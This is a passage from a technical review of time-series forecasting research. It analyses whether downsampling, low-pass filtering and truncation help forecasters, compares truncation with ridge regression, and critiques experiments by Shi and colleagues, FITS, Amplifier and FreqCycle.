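The last factor reflects how slowly the distance to the nearest example shrinks as data accumulate in many dimensions. The best d now grows only in proportion to ln D/ln ln D. Going from 10,000 samples to 160,000 raises it by about 16%, compared with a factor of four in the data-rich case with α = 2. The paper separates the cases using the ratio D/(NL), which it describes as a very approximate guide. The ratio includes the window length because overlapping windows are not independent samples.

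The formulas also suggest that removing detail should help more at long forecast horizons if the forecast's intrinsic dimension, d(T), grows in proportion to the horizon T. Shi and colleagues take the noise V to be proportional to T²·d(T), so doubling T would then multiply V by eight and cut the best d by a factor of 2.8 when α = 2. Removing detail did help more at long horizons in N-HiTS, but not in PatchTST. Shi and colleagues did not test this prediction, as all their experiments used T = 192, and K₁ may also change with T. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites later work on tuned linear models in which the relationship between forecast horizon and useful look-back length varied between datasets.

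### Downsampling as a cut to the leading directions

Shi and colleagues apply this theory by treating downsampling as a projection onto the leading directions. The projection reduces a window's effective dimension from d to a smaller number, and the same formula gives the new loss at that number. Removing a few directions lowers the loss when d is above its optimum, because estimation error falls by more than the error from lost information rises, but any removal raises the loss when d is already below the optimum.

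A simplified version of the formula makes the trade-off concrete. Setting α = 2, leaving out the model-size term and choosing convenient units gives

$$\text{loss}(d)=\frac1d+c\,d$$

where c is inversely proportional to the amount of training data. The minimum is at $d=1/\sqrt c$. Suppose that the window holds one week of hourly values and that each value adds a direction, so d = 168. Keeping every second value reduces d to 84.

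| Training data | c | Best d | Loss at d = 168 | Loss at d = 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0228 | 0.0203 |
| 16 times as much | 0.00000625 | 400 | 0.0070 | 0.0124 |

Downsampling lowers the loss by 11% with the original data but raises it by 77% with 16 times as much data. The hidden directions add about 0.006 to the loss in both cases, but the reduction in estimation error shrinks from 0.0084 to 0.0005 with the larger dataset.

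Even when d is above its optimum, a large cut can overshoot and raise the loss. In this example, dividing d by a factor k lowers the loss only if d is more than √k times its optimum. Halving d therefore helps only above 141 directions, and keeping a quarter helps only above 200. At d = 168, 41% more training data would cancel the benefit of halving.

Shi and colleagues found, as expected, that downsampling 336-step windows lowered the error on Weather and raised it on Traffic, which has far more channels. These experiments add to the other evidence on training data, but the theoretical step also needs to be examined separately.

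### High frequency and low variance

The projection argument works only if downsampling removes the directions with the least variance. Shi and colleagues assume that it does, though they say its precise effect is unknown. They support the assumption with forecasting results from FITS, PatchTST and their own downsampling experiments. This is partly circular, since the assumption is supposed to explain those results. None of the results measures the variance of the removed directions either.

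Read literally, one sentence in the appendix places higher frequencies on "the large-eigenvalue directions", meaning those with the most variance. Downsampling would then remove the most important part of the window. This is probably a slip, because the same sentence describes the hidden directions as unimportant, and the rest of the argument depends on high frequencies having small variance.

*Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups* (Thornton, 2026) shows when the assumption holds for series in which each value is a linear combination of the previous p values plus a random shock. For such series, each principal direction of a window is a sum of at most p sine waves, plus components that fade with distance from the window's two ends. The waves have the frequencies at which the series' power equals the variance of that direction. Ranking directions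 by variance therefore ranks frequencies by power, so high frequencies come last only if power falls as frequency rises.

That is true of many smooth series. If each value keeps 0.9 of the previous value's deviation from the mean, the slowest waves have 361 times the power of the fastest. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that the k-th component of a random walk accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first twelve components hold about 95%, and the share left after d components is roughly 0.61/d, which declines at the same rate as the first term of the worked example. But if each value tends to reverse the previous deviation, with a factor of −0.9, the fastest waves have 361 times the power of the slowest. Downsampling such a series would discard or distort its leading directions.

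Periodic series fit neither pattern. In a 480-hour window, the 8-hour harmonic of a stable daily cycle, at index 60, may have far more variance than the slower waves at indices 41 to 59. Keeping the leading directions would then preserve the harmonic, whereas a FITS filter with a 10-hour cutoff deletes it and keeps weaker waves at lower indices. FITS improved greatly on ETTh1 when its cutoff first admitted the 8-hour harmonic, as one would expect if ranking waves by variance differs from ranking them by frequency.

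Skipping values without filtering aliases fast waves into slow ones, so it is not a projection onto slow waves. Treating it as one is still a reasonable approximation when power falls steeply with frequency, because the aliased waves are then small.

### Low variance and predictive value

Even if high frequencies have low variance, they may still be useful for forecasting. Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, give the relevant quantity for a linear model. The squared correlation between the outcome and the j-th component is proportional to

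$$\lambda_j\,\theta_j^2$$

where θⱼ is the component's true coefficient. Variance is only the first factor. Choosing components by λⱼ alone can, in the worst case, select the least relevant ones.

A small input can matter when a forecast extrapolates a slope. Suppose a smooth series continues at its current rate, so the forecast h steps ahead is the latest value plus h times the last change. The last change may be tiny compared with the overall variation, but at h = 192 the forecast multiplies it by 192 and its variance by 36,864. Shi and colleagues' theory covers such a series only if K₁ is very large, and then their limit on how much hidden directions can raise the error is too loose to be useful.

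Statisticians have disagreed about this risk for decades. *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) recounts how David Cox objected in 1968 that an outcome might depend mainly on the least important principal component. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey replied in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent such an outcome, while nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Cook thought it optimistic to expect the predictors' variation alone to show which components matter.

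Some real datasets support Cox. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) found that the seventh and ninth components seemed important in a dataset on ash, and that standard methods suppressed them too strongly. In physics, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) found that choosing components by variance alone could give suboptimal predictions. *A note on the variance in principal component regression* (van der Veen, 2023) points out that one cannot tell from the components' variances whether an important component has been omitted. Such an omission can even increase the variance of the estimates, which the method is usually meant to reduce.

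*The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) shows that with many predictors, each component kept adds only a little variance, while dropping one important component can add a large bias. A forecaster who knows little about which components matter should therefore hesitate to drop many of them.

Mosteller and Tukey's optimism is easier to defend for stable cycles. A wave that continues unchanged into the future contributes its variance to the outcome, so losing it from the input raises the error by at most that variance. Ranking by variance is then sensible, though it may keep fast harmonics that a low-pass filter would remove. Other methods avoid relying on variance by using future values to choose directions. *Least Squares for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses reduced-rank regression to keep the directions that best predict the next state of the series.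 *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)* (2012) ranks combinations of several series by how forecastable they are.

### Patching and shorter windows

The theory fits patching only loosely. Shi and colleagues attribute the success of patches to the removal of high-frequency features, but PatchTST's projection normally keeps every value in a patch, so the effective dimension of the input need not change. It would be more natural to account for patching through N, because sharing coefficients between patches leaves fewer to estimate and so allows a larger d. That would agree with PatchTST's ability to use long windows, but it would attribute the benefit to a simpler model rather than to the removal of detail.

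The theory also uses one number, d, for two kinds of restriction. Halving the length of a window makes similar frequencies harder to distinguish but doesn't change the highest frequency the window can show. Keeping every second value of the full window lowers that highest frequency without making similar frequencies harder to distinguish. Both may halve d, but their effects on error can differ greatly. In Nie and colleagues' Traffic experiment, 96 values spread over 380 hours gave lower error than the latest 96 hourly values. Counting directions does not identify the important ones, so d alone cannot explain this result, though Shi and colleagues could attribute it to the longer, thinner window showing more important directions.

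Other theories of window length predict that the loss falls in steps instead of along a smooth power law. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) considers a model that must forecast many different processes, each depending on its last P values. The model needs a window longer than P to reach the minimum error on all of them, because it uses the additional values to identify which process it is seeing. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* adds that a window longer than P is not always enough for periodic series, whose errors keep falling until the window covers nearly a whole cycle. For hourly traffic, extending the window from 20 hours to 24 may therefore help far more than extending it from 30 to 34, a difference that a power law in d does not capture.

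### Truncation compared with ridge regression

Downsampling and low-pass filtering are drastic ways to save estimation error, because a direction is either kept or lost. Ridge regression makes a gradual reduction. It keeps the whole window and adds a penalty, γ times the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, show that this multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient of the j-th principal direction by

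$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\gamma}$$

If λⱼ = 1/j² and γ = 0.0001, ridge regression keeps 99% of the coefficient for direction 10, half for direction 100, and 26% for direction 168. It therefore acts as a soft low-pass filter when high frequencies have low variance.

For n samples with noise variance σ² and true coefficients βⱼ, the error of ridge regression beyond the unavoidable noise is

$$\sum_j\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\gamma}\right)^2+\beta_j^2\lambda_j\left(\frac{\gamma}{\lambda_j+\gamma}\right)^2\right]$$

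The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. Truncation, which uses only the leading directions, adds σ²/n to the error for each direction it keeps and βⱼ²λⱼ for each one it deletes. The worked example has λⱼ = 1/j², βⱼ = 1 and σ²/n = c, so the same formula gives the error of ridge regression there, which is lowest when the penalty is γ = c.

| Training data | Method | Loss, full window | Loss, every second value |
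|---|---|---|---|
| Original amount | No penalty | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Original amount | Ridge | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| 16 times as much | No penalty | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 16 times as much | Ridge | 0.007 | 0.012 |

With the original data, halving the input lowers the loss when the model has no penalty, but raises it from 0.016 to 0.019 when the model has a well-chosen ridge penalty. Ridge regression on the full window also beats the best possible truncation, which has a loss of 0.020. The weak directions still contain a little information, and shrinking their coefficients lets the model use some of it without incurring all of the estimation error. With abundant data, the penalty has little effect.

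The example favours ridge regression because all the true coefficients are equal. If only the leading directions matter, truncation can be much better. Dhillon and colleagues construct a case in which one strong direction carries the whole signal and many weaker ones carry only noise. Ridge regression does badly there because a penalty large enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the useful coefficient. With 1,000 useless directions and one useful direction of ten times their variance, its error is more than ten times that of truncation, whatever the penalty. They also prove that keeping only the directions with λⱼ ≥ γ never gives more than four times the error of ridge regression with penalty γ. Because this truncation is by variance, the guarantee covers a low-pass filter only when the frequencies it removes are the ones with the least variance.

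In simulations in *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025), ridge regression did worse than truncation when the signal was concentrated in the leading directions, but truncation's error grew rapidly as more of the signal lay elsewhere. *Double Descent* (2024) explains that the two methods behave most alike when variances divide cleanly into large and small ones. The power law in Shi and colleagues' theory has no such gap, so the choice between truncation and ridge regression matters most for the many directions with intermediate variance.

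Neural forecasters may shrink weak directions without an explicit penalty. Gradient descent that starts from zero fits strong directions first, so stopping early leaves the coefficients of weak ones small. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear regression with a correctly specified model, suitably stopped gradient descent has at most a constant factor times the error of ridge regression, and sometimes far less. Early stopping is therefore a serious alternative to deleting part of the input.

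Deleting directions may also be unnecessary when the model has more coefficients than samples. Shi and colleagues' estimation term grows steadily with d, but Xu and Hsu show that this is accurate only while d is well below the number of samples n. In their noise-free case, the error equals the variance of the omitted directions multiplied by n/(n − d), which becomes very large as d approaches n. When d exceeds n and least squares chooses the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly, the error falls again. Using every direction then gives a lower error than any truncation with d below n, although with enough noise it can be best to keep almost none.

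Shi and colleagues report that stronger weight decay, the neural-network counterpart of a ridge penalty, could improve their linear models on the ETT sets and Exchange but made little difference on larger datasets, which agrees with their account of estimation error. A fair downsampling experiment therefore has to tune weight decay and stopping time separately for the full and the thinned input. Otherwise, thinning may lower error only because the model with the full input was insufficiently regularised.

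## Whether high frequencies matter least

The theory of Shi and colleagues assumes that fast variation is the least important part of a window. Papers that filter or smooth their input often give the same justification, but it combines three claims: that high frequencies carry little energy, that they are mostly noise, and that they do not help the forecast. High frequencies can carry little energy without being mostly noise, and even if they are mostly noise, they can still help the forecast.

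### Energy, noise and predictive value

The first claim is often true, and a spectrum is enough to check it, because a component's energy is its squared magnitude, $|X_k|^2$. *Fourier Basis Mapping* (2025) examines the spectra of twelve datasets and finds that series recorded every few minutes have most of their energy at low frequencies, especially PEMS (five-minute road traffic data). This is partly because finer sampling moves the same daily cycle lower in the spectrum. In the four hourly datasets (ETTh1, ETTh2, Electricity and Traffic), energy is consistently high at multiples of index 14. In a 336-hour window, these are the daily cycle and its harmonics, some of which have high frequencies.

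A component with low energy can still be predictable. Suppose a frequency band contributes variance E to the forecast horizon, and the input window makes a share ρ of it predictable. Omitting the band then adds ρE to the error. A small E limits this increase but does not determine ρ. Even a small increase can matter, because it should be compared with the remaining error rather than the whole signal. On Electricity at T = 96, good models have an MSE of about 0.13 on a scale where the total variance is about 1. Omitting a fully predictable band with 2% of the variance would add 0.02 to the MSE, raising it by about 15%.

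High energy does not make a component predictable either. A random walk has most of its energy at the lowest frequencies, yet nobody can forecast where it will drift. *FAIM* (2025), a paper on classifying time series, warns that filtering can remove useful fast detail and leave slow noise, such as the effects of systematic errors in data collection.

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about noise from measurements of energy. *TA-SparseMG* (2026) introduces a forecasting model that smooths its input at several scales, and checks the smoothing by comparing the share of energy in the top quarter of frequencies before and after. A lower share confirms that the smoothing dampens high frequencies, but the share would also fall if the lost energy had been predictable.

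The last inference, that a noisy band is useless, fails for two reasons. First, a band can be mostly noise and still contain something predictable. In a 480-hour window, the upper half of the spectrum has 120 indices, six of which belong to harmonics of the daily cycle. If noise makes up 90% of the energy there, a stable daily pattern could still account for the other 10%, at those six indices. Second, unpredictable variation in the past can be essential for forecasting. A daily change in a random walk doesn't help predict the next one, but it permanently moves the level, which is why filtering hurt FITS on share prices.

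### Why long horizons disfavour fast cycles

A better argument against fast components is that their timing errors grow faster. If a model's estimate of a cycle's frequency is off by 1%, its forecast drifts another 3.6 degrees out of phase with every cycle. After 96 hours, the forecast of a 24-hour cycle is about 14 degrees out of phase after four repeats, while that of a 2-hour cycle is about 173 degrees out after 48, so its peaks fall nearly where the series has troughs.

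For a wave of amplitude a, the mean squared error caused by a phase error φ is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\big(a\cos\theta-a\cos(\theta+\varphi)\big)^2\,d\theta=a^2(1-\cos\varphi)$$

Leaving the wave out costs $a^2/2$, its full power. Including it therefore pays only if cos φ is greater than one half, which means a phase error below 60 degrees. With a 1% frequency error, the forecast reaches that limit after 16.7 cycles:

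| Cycle | Phase error at hour 96 | Cost of including it at hour 96 | Better left out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 14° | 0.03a² | 400 hours |
| 12 hours | 29° | 0.12a² | 200 hours |
| 8 hours | 43° | 0.27a² | 133 hours |
| 4 hours | 86° | 0.94a² | 67 hours |
| 2 hours | 173° | 1.99a² | 33 hours |

These errors apply to the end of the horizon. Averaged over all 96 hours, the squared error from including the 4-hour cycle is only 0.34a², because its timing is good at first, so the cycle is still worth including. For the 2-hour cycle the average is 0.96a², which is too high to justify including it.

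A forecaster can also include a wave at reduced size. Fei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifier*, use a general identity for two waves of different amplitudes. If the forecast has amplitude b, the cost is

$$\tfrac12\left(a^2+b^2-2ab\cos\varphi\right)$$

This is smallest at b = a cos φ. With a phase error of 60 degrees, a half-sized wave gives an error of 0.375a², less than either the full wave or none. When the phase error varies from one window to the next, the best b is a times the average cosine. Training on squared error therefore teaches a model to shrink unreliable waves without a filter, and the model can do so gradually as the horizon lengthens, whereas a fixed cutoff removes them from the first hour of the forecast onward.

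The argument also assumes that the two cycles have the same percentage error in frequency. This assumption suits a process whose overall pace is uncertain, such as a machine running 1% fast, better than a model that estimates frequencies from a noisy window. The precision of such an estimate, in cycles per hour, depends on the window's length and the wave's strength relative to the noise, but hardly on its frequency. An error of one cycle in 2,400 hours shifts the phase of both the 24-hour cycle and the 2-hour cycle by 14 degrees at hour 96. Fast cycles are then harder to forecast only if they are weaker or less regular.

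### Fast variation that follows the clock

The phase argument fails for variation tied to the time of day. A daily cycle in hourly data lasts exactly 24 steps, so a model can learn its period, and therefore the periods of its harmonics, without error. It can then predict the timing of the cycle and its harmonics as accurately 30 days ahead as one day ahead.

For example, suppose a road is busy during a three-hour rush every morning and quiet for the other 21 hours. The 24-hour and 12-hour waves together account for only 51% of the variance of this pattern. Including all harmonics with periods of 4 hours or longer raises the share to 93%, and faster waves, which sharpen the edges of the rush, account for the rest. A filter that removes cycles shorter than 10 hours from the forecast would lose 49% of the pattern's variance at every horizon, although the whole pattern is predictable. This is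 consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues, in which FITS improved greatly on Traffic when they raised its cutoff.

Real rush hours vary from day to day, which reintroduces a milder phase error. If congestion starts early or late at random, the phase error is again larger for fast harmonics than for slow ones. But these timing errors do not accumulate with the horizon, so they justify weakening the fastest harmonics by about the same amount at all lead times.

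Harmonics may also be easier for attention to preserve. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) combined a slow wave, sin(8t), with either sin(128t) or sin(117t). The forecast preserved sin(128t) much better even though it is the faster of the two, so speed alone cannot explain the difference. The slow wave dominates the attention scores, so the model tends to match moments at which the slow wave looks alike. Because sin(128t) completes exactly 16 cycles for each slow one, it is also identical at those moments. The wave sin(117t) differs from one slow cycle to the next, so attention mixes incompatible values.

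### The case for treating fast variation as noise

Xu and colleagues describe the components that FITS deletes as noise, and also as beyond what the model can learn. The second reason is a weaker claim, because it leaves open that another model could predict them.

You, Yang and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for small datasets in *LoFT-LLM*. They argue that neural networks learn slow components faster and from fewer examples than fast ones, and that noise in the training targets interferes with learning the slow patterns. They therefore train their first module to predict a future from which a low-pass filter has removed the fast components. The module works on overlapping patches of the input, which it transforms to the frequency domain.

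Whether filtered targets help depends on the model. In an ordinary linear regression, each output has its own weights, and fitting filtered targets gives exactly the same result as fitting the original targets and filtering the forecast, so the slow part of the forecast does not change. Filtering the targets can improve the slow part only if learning the fast part interferes with learning it, for example because the two share layers or the number of training steps is limited. Such interference is plausible in a deep network trained on a few hundred values.

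LoFT-LLM keeps the fast components, however. You et al. train the slow module, freeze it, and then train a second network on the high-pass-filtered input to predict what is missing from the slow forecast. A large language model, Qwen3-8B, then receives both forecasts and background information in a text prompt and adjusts the sum of the forecasts.

They tested the system on 675 days of purchases and redemptions of investment funds and on 8,760 hours of solar power. Its mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome, was on average 26.5% lower than the best competing model's on the fund data and 15.4% lower on the solar data. With only about 60 days of fund data for training, its error was 0.661, compared with 1.622 for the next best model.

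These gains are large, but the prompt contains more than past values. It lists interest rates and views of fund-related pages for the days to be forecast, and for solar power it lists weather variables for the hours to be forecast. You et al. note that purely frequency-based competitors cannot use such context. The system's error with 60 days of training data equals its one-day-ahead error with the full training set, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from this information and from the language model's earlier training.

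You et al. also removed parts of the system. Removing the language model did more harm than removing the frequency modules on the fund data, but less on the solar data. Because the slow and fast frequency modules were removed together, this test cannot show whether separating out the fast components helped. Another test scored only the slowest 40% of the spectrum, where the system lowered the error of three existing forecasters by 23% on average. This supports the claim that the system improves forecasts of slow components, but the test does not measure the value of the fast ones.

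FITS, the competitor that does discard fast components, did badly on both datasets. Its error in forecasting the solar data ten hours ahead was 0.137, compared with 0.056 for FreTS, a network that processes the whole spectrum. FreTS is also nonlinear, so the filter is only one possible reason for the difference. But the result does not support discarding fast components when data are scarce.

### Removing a third of the spectrum

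The most direct test is to delete one band at a time and retrain the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Frequencies Are Created Equal*, did this with a standard Transformer and L = T = 96. They transformed the training inputs, set the lowest, middle or highest third of the spectrum to zero, and transformed them back. A separate model learned from each version, and another learned from the unaltered inputs. These are the resulting MSEs:

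| Dataset | All frequencies | Without lowest third | Without middle third | Without highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.0221 | 0.0839 | 0.0723 | 0.0116 |
| ETTm2 | 0.0601 | 0.0185 | 0.0852 | 0.0511 |
| ETTh1 | 0.0475 | 0.1333 | 0.0543 | 0.0409 |
| ETTh2 | 0.5288 | 0.2559 | 0.1396 | 0.1041 |
| Exchange | 0.0436 | 0.0482 | 0.0156 | 0.0157 |
| Weather | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0011 |

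According to the abstract, removing high frequencies harms forecasts in some scenarios, but the table contains no such case. Removing the highest third of frequencies lowered the error on five datasets and left it unchanged on Weather. Taken at face value, these results support discarding high frequencies more strongly than the paper does.

However, the highest third contains only cycles shorter than about three time steps, because a 96-step window has frequency indices 0 to 48. That means cycles under about three hours in ETTh1 and 45 minutes in ETTm1. The lowest third holds the trend, the daily cycle and, in hourly data, the daily cycle's harmonics down to six hours. A FITS filter that cuts everything faster than 10 hours removes much more than deleting the highest third does.

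Other results in the table are hard to attribute to the data. Removing the lowest third of frequencies cut the error by 69% on ETTm2 and by half on ETTh2, even though it deleted the trend and the daily cycle. On ETTh2, every deletion reduced the error, which suggests that the model with all frequencies had trained badly. The table's errors are also far below those in the paper's main results, where the best model scores 0.324 on ETTm1 and 0.157 on Weather, so the experiment must have covered something narrower, perhaps one channel or a few windows.

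The experiment controls for model size, because every version of the input has 96 values and feeds the same architecture. It controls less well for tuning, because Zhang and colleagues describe a single standard setting for all the models, and a Transformer that overfits the unaltered input might need only stronger regularisation. They also describe filtering only the training inputs. If the test inputs kept all their frequencies, the models trained on filtered inputs were tested on a kind of input they had not seen in training.

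Zhang and colleagues then compare FITS with their own model, which forecasts each frequency separately and learns how much weight to give it. Their model had lower error in all 12 settings (for example, 0.126 against 0.134 on Electricity at T = 96). They present this as evidence against discarding high frequencies. But the published FITS score on Electricity comes from a filter that removes only about the top ninth of the spectrum, and the two models differ in many other ways.

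### Removing or amplifying weak components

Fei and colleagues studied low-energy components, which they define as those with small amplitude, whatever their frequency. Removing these components from the input raised the error of all four models they tried: PatchTST, DLinear, RLinear (a linear model with instance normalisation) and FreTS. This shows that low-energy components are not all noise. It is only indirect evidence about high-frequency components, although the two groups overlap heavily in data such as ETTm1.

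They attribute models' neglect of weak components to the loss. Early in training, a network's outputs are close to zero, so each component contributes roughly its squared amplitude to the loss. A wave with a tenth of the amplitude contributes a hundredth as much, and training reduces the larger errors first. In tests on artificial signals, iTransformer, PatchTST and DLinear all reproduced strong waves and missed weak ones, whether the weak ones were slow or fast. The same effect can protect a model from overfitting when training stops early if the weak components are noise, but it is harmful if they are predictable.

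The remedy, energy amplification, adds a mirror image of the spectrum to the original. If K is the highest index, each coefficient becomes

$$X^{\text{amp}}_k=X_k+X_{K-k}$$

A weak fast component thus gains energy from a strong slow one. The model forecasts from the combined series, and a linear layer then uses the mirrored input spectrum to estimate what to subtract from the forecast.

The name may be misleading. Positions k and K − k receive the same sum, so the weak component is no larger relative to the strong one than before. The linear layer used for the subtraction may matter more, since it connects every input coefficient, weak or strong, directly to the forecast.

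In the ablation, Fei and colleagues removed the technique from their model:

| Dataset | Without amplification | With amplification | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.393 | 0.371 | 5.6% |
| ETTm2 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 3.5% |
| Weather | 0.184 | 0.156 | 15.1% |

The two models in this comparison differ in size, because the reduced model also lacks the extra linear layer. A fairer control would remove the mirrored spectrum but keep a layer of the same size, and would tune both versions equally.

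Fei and colleagues link the large gain on Weather to the butterfly effect, in which a small disturbance eventually changes the weather far away. That effect is one reason distant weather is hard to predict, but it does not imply that small fluctuations at one station improve a forecast.

They also added the technique to existing models on ETTm1. The error fell by 9.8% on average for two Transformers, iTransformer and Autoformer, and by 3.6% for SparseTSF and DLinear. Because every step of the technique is linear, amplification can only change how DLinear trains, not which patterns it can represent. Toner and Darlow's closed-form regression, which fits weak components as fully as strong ones, was only slightly better than gradient training. For linear models with long windows, at least, neglecting weak components seems to increase error only slightly.

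On Traffic, Amplifier had an average error of 0.482, well above iTransformer's 0.428. Fei and colleagues explain that the periodic information in Traffic lies in strong components, which need no amplification. This is compatible with the rush-hour example, because the harmonics of a sharp daily pattern can be both high-frequency and strong.

### Modelling the middle and high bands

*FreqCycle* argues that forecasters neglect middle and high frequencies, which it associates with short-term fluctuations and aperiodic behaviour. The first part of its model learns a repeating daily or weekly pattern, with one value for each hour of the cycle, and subtracts it from the window. The second part forecasts the remainder. It cuts the remainder into short segments, pads each segment with zeros to the original length and takes the segment's Fourier transform. It then combines the spectra with learned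 weights, returns to the time domain and applies a small network.

The paper shows that the second part raises the proportion of energy at middle and high frequencies. Some of that increase is artificial, because cutting a smooth wave into pieces surrounded by zeros creates abrupt edges, which have high-frequency energy even if the wave had none. The increase is therefore not evidence that the model has extracted more information at those frequencies.

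The ablations are more useful. With L = T = 96, they give these MSEs:

| Version | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.438 | 0.159 |
| Without the learned cycle | 0.375 | 0.292 | 0.501 | 0.179 |
| Ordinary network in place of the frequency module | 0.379 | 0.302 | 0.444 | 0.161 |

In *FreqCycle*, replacing the frequency module raised the error by about 7% on ETTh2 but by less than 2% on Traffic and Weather. Removing the learned cycle raised it by 14% on Traffic and 13% on Weather. *FreqCycle* calls the learned cycle its low-frequency part, but a pattern with a separate value for every hour can contain all the harmonics of the day. A learned filter with no fixed cutoff then reshapes the pattern. Much of the useful fast variation in Traffic may therefore reach the forecast through the learned cycle.

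The controls are again incomplete. The ordinary network is a reasonable substitute for the frequency module, but the two may not have the same number of parameters. The search settings include four learning rates, three batch sizes, two hidden sizes and five random seeds. Choosing the best seed along with the other settings would favour the model with the larger search. Most of the competing models' averages match those in *Amplifier* to three decimals, so they probably come from earlier publications and not from an equally thorough search. An unequal search could account for margins as small as the one on Electricity, 0.168 against 0.170 for the next best model.

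*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) argues that comparisons overlook important design differences between models and so produce misleading results, a general criticism that applies here. Another problem is the field's reliance on errors aggregated over all forecasting windows, which Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto criticise. Such an average cannot show whether a model that emphasises fast components forecasts them any better, but reporting the error separately for each frequency band would.

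*FreqCycle* also replaced its frequency module with the low-pass filter from FITS. The error rose from 0.282 to 0.294 on ETTh2, from 0.139 to 0.143 on Electricity and from 0.438 to 0.449 on Traffic. *FreqCycle* concludes that filtering misses critical components. But a learnable filter, which has no fixed cutoff, did about as badly on ETTh2 (0.293) and Electricity (0.143), so the higher error on these two datasets may come from the architecture rather than the missing frequencies.

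The low-pass version had a lower error than the ordinary network on ETTh2 (0.294 against 0.302) but a higher one on Traffic (0.449 against 0.444). These differences are small, and the two versions differ in more than the filter. Still, the results are in the direction predicted by Shi and colleagues' theory, since ETTh2 has seven channels of training data and Traffic has 862.

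## How the benefit changes with the amount of training data

If detail in the input hurts a model only because the model has too few training examples, the best resolution should rise with the amount of training data. Shi and colleagues tested this prediction by downsampling windows from the Weather and Traffic datasets. They also ran a larger set of experiments on the length of the look-back window, which their theory treats in the same way.

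### Downsampling Weather and Traffic

On both datasets, the task was to forecast T = 192 steps from a window of L = 336. Shi and colleagues interpolated each window to a shorter length and trained a network to forecast from the result, using several input lengths and several amounts of training data. The network consisted of gated layers. Each layer computes two linear functions of its input x, squeezes one of them into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two value by value:

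$$W_1(x)\odot\text{sigmoid}(W_2(x))$$

The second function controls how much of the first passes through. The Traffic network had four layers of width 512, and the Weather network had two of width 192.

Downsampling lowered the error on Weather but raised it on Traffic. On Weather, the best input length also grew with the amount of training data. Shi and colleagues attribute these results to estimation error in the weaker directions of the window, an error that shrinks as training data increase. They add that the best window for Traffic is longer than 336 steps, so every direction in a 336-step window is still useful.

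They plot the errors as curves and discuss only the direction of the change, but the theory also predicts its size. If α = 2, ten times as much data should roughly triple the best number of directions, and comparing this with the measured growth would be a stricter test. They also don't specify the kind of interpolation, which matters because only some kinds prevent aliasing.

### How much data each dataset holds

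The paper lists 12,185 training windows per channel for Traffic and 36,792 for Weather. Multiplied by 862 and 21 channels, these give about 10.5 million and 0.77 million windows. The listed counts match a window of 96 steps. A training example in this experiment covers 528 steps (336 of input and 192 of forecast), which reduces the totals slightly:

| Training data | Weather | Traffic | Traffic relative to Weather |
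|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 36,887 | 12,280 | 0.33 |
| Days covered | 256 | 512 | 2 |
| Overlapping examples, all channels | 0.76 million | 10.1 million | 13 |
| Non-overlapping examples, all channels | 1,449 | 19,826 | 14 |

Two neighbouring examples share 527 of their 528 steps, so the last row is a better guide to how much a model can learn. It still overstates the amount, because nearby roads have related traffic, and temperature and humidity at one station are related too. If all the channels in each dataset were copies of a single series, Weather would provide more data than Traffic, since it has three times as many time steps. Traffic therefore has far more data only if its 862 sensors provide at least partly independent examples.

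### What else differs between the two datasets

Weather has a reading every 10 minutes and Traffic has one every hour. A 336-step input therefore spans 56 hours of Weather and 14 days of Traffic, and the forecasts cover 32 hours and 8 days. Halving the input leaves Weather with a value every 20 minutes, enough to represent cycles as short as 40 minutes. It leaves Traffic with a value every two hours, which removes all cycles shorter than four hours, including some that make up the rush-hour pattern. Weather's input would have to shrink from 336 values to 56 to be as coarse as Traffic's is before halving.

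An experiment on ETTh1 suggests that the sampling interval matters more than the amount of data. *MSAR* kept only every sixth value of a 576-hour window, and the errors of PatchTST and DLinear rose.

| Dataset | Overlapping training examples | Original interval | Effect of downsampling on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 54,000 | 1 hour | Rose |
| Weather | 0.76 million | 10 minutes | Fell |
| Traffic | 10.1 million | 1 hour | Rose |

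Downsampling helped only the series with the finest sampling, not ETTh1, which should have benefited most if the amount of data decided the outcome. Three datasets are too few to be conclusive, and *MSAR* used different models, a longer forecast horizon and simple skipping. Still, the table fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that neighbouring readings are nearly redundant at ten-minute intervals but not at hourly ones.

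The Traffic network also had about 14 times as many hidden-layer weights as the Weather network, because the number of weights in a square layer is the square of its width. In the theory, larger models have a lower best number of directions, so the larger network should have made downsampling more useful on Traffic, but it was less useful there. The difference in network size also makes the comparison hard to interpret. If the number of regions grew in proportion to the number of weights, the 14-fold larger network would almost exactly cancel the effect of the 13-fold larger dataset. Under the theory, the contrast would then have to come from something other than the amount of data, such as less noise in Traffic.

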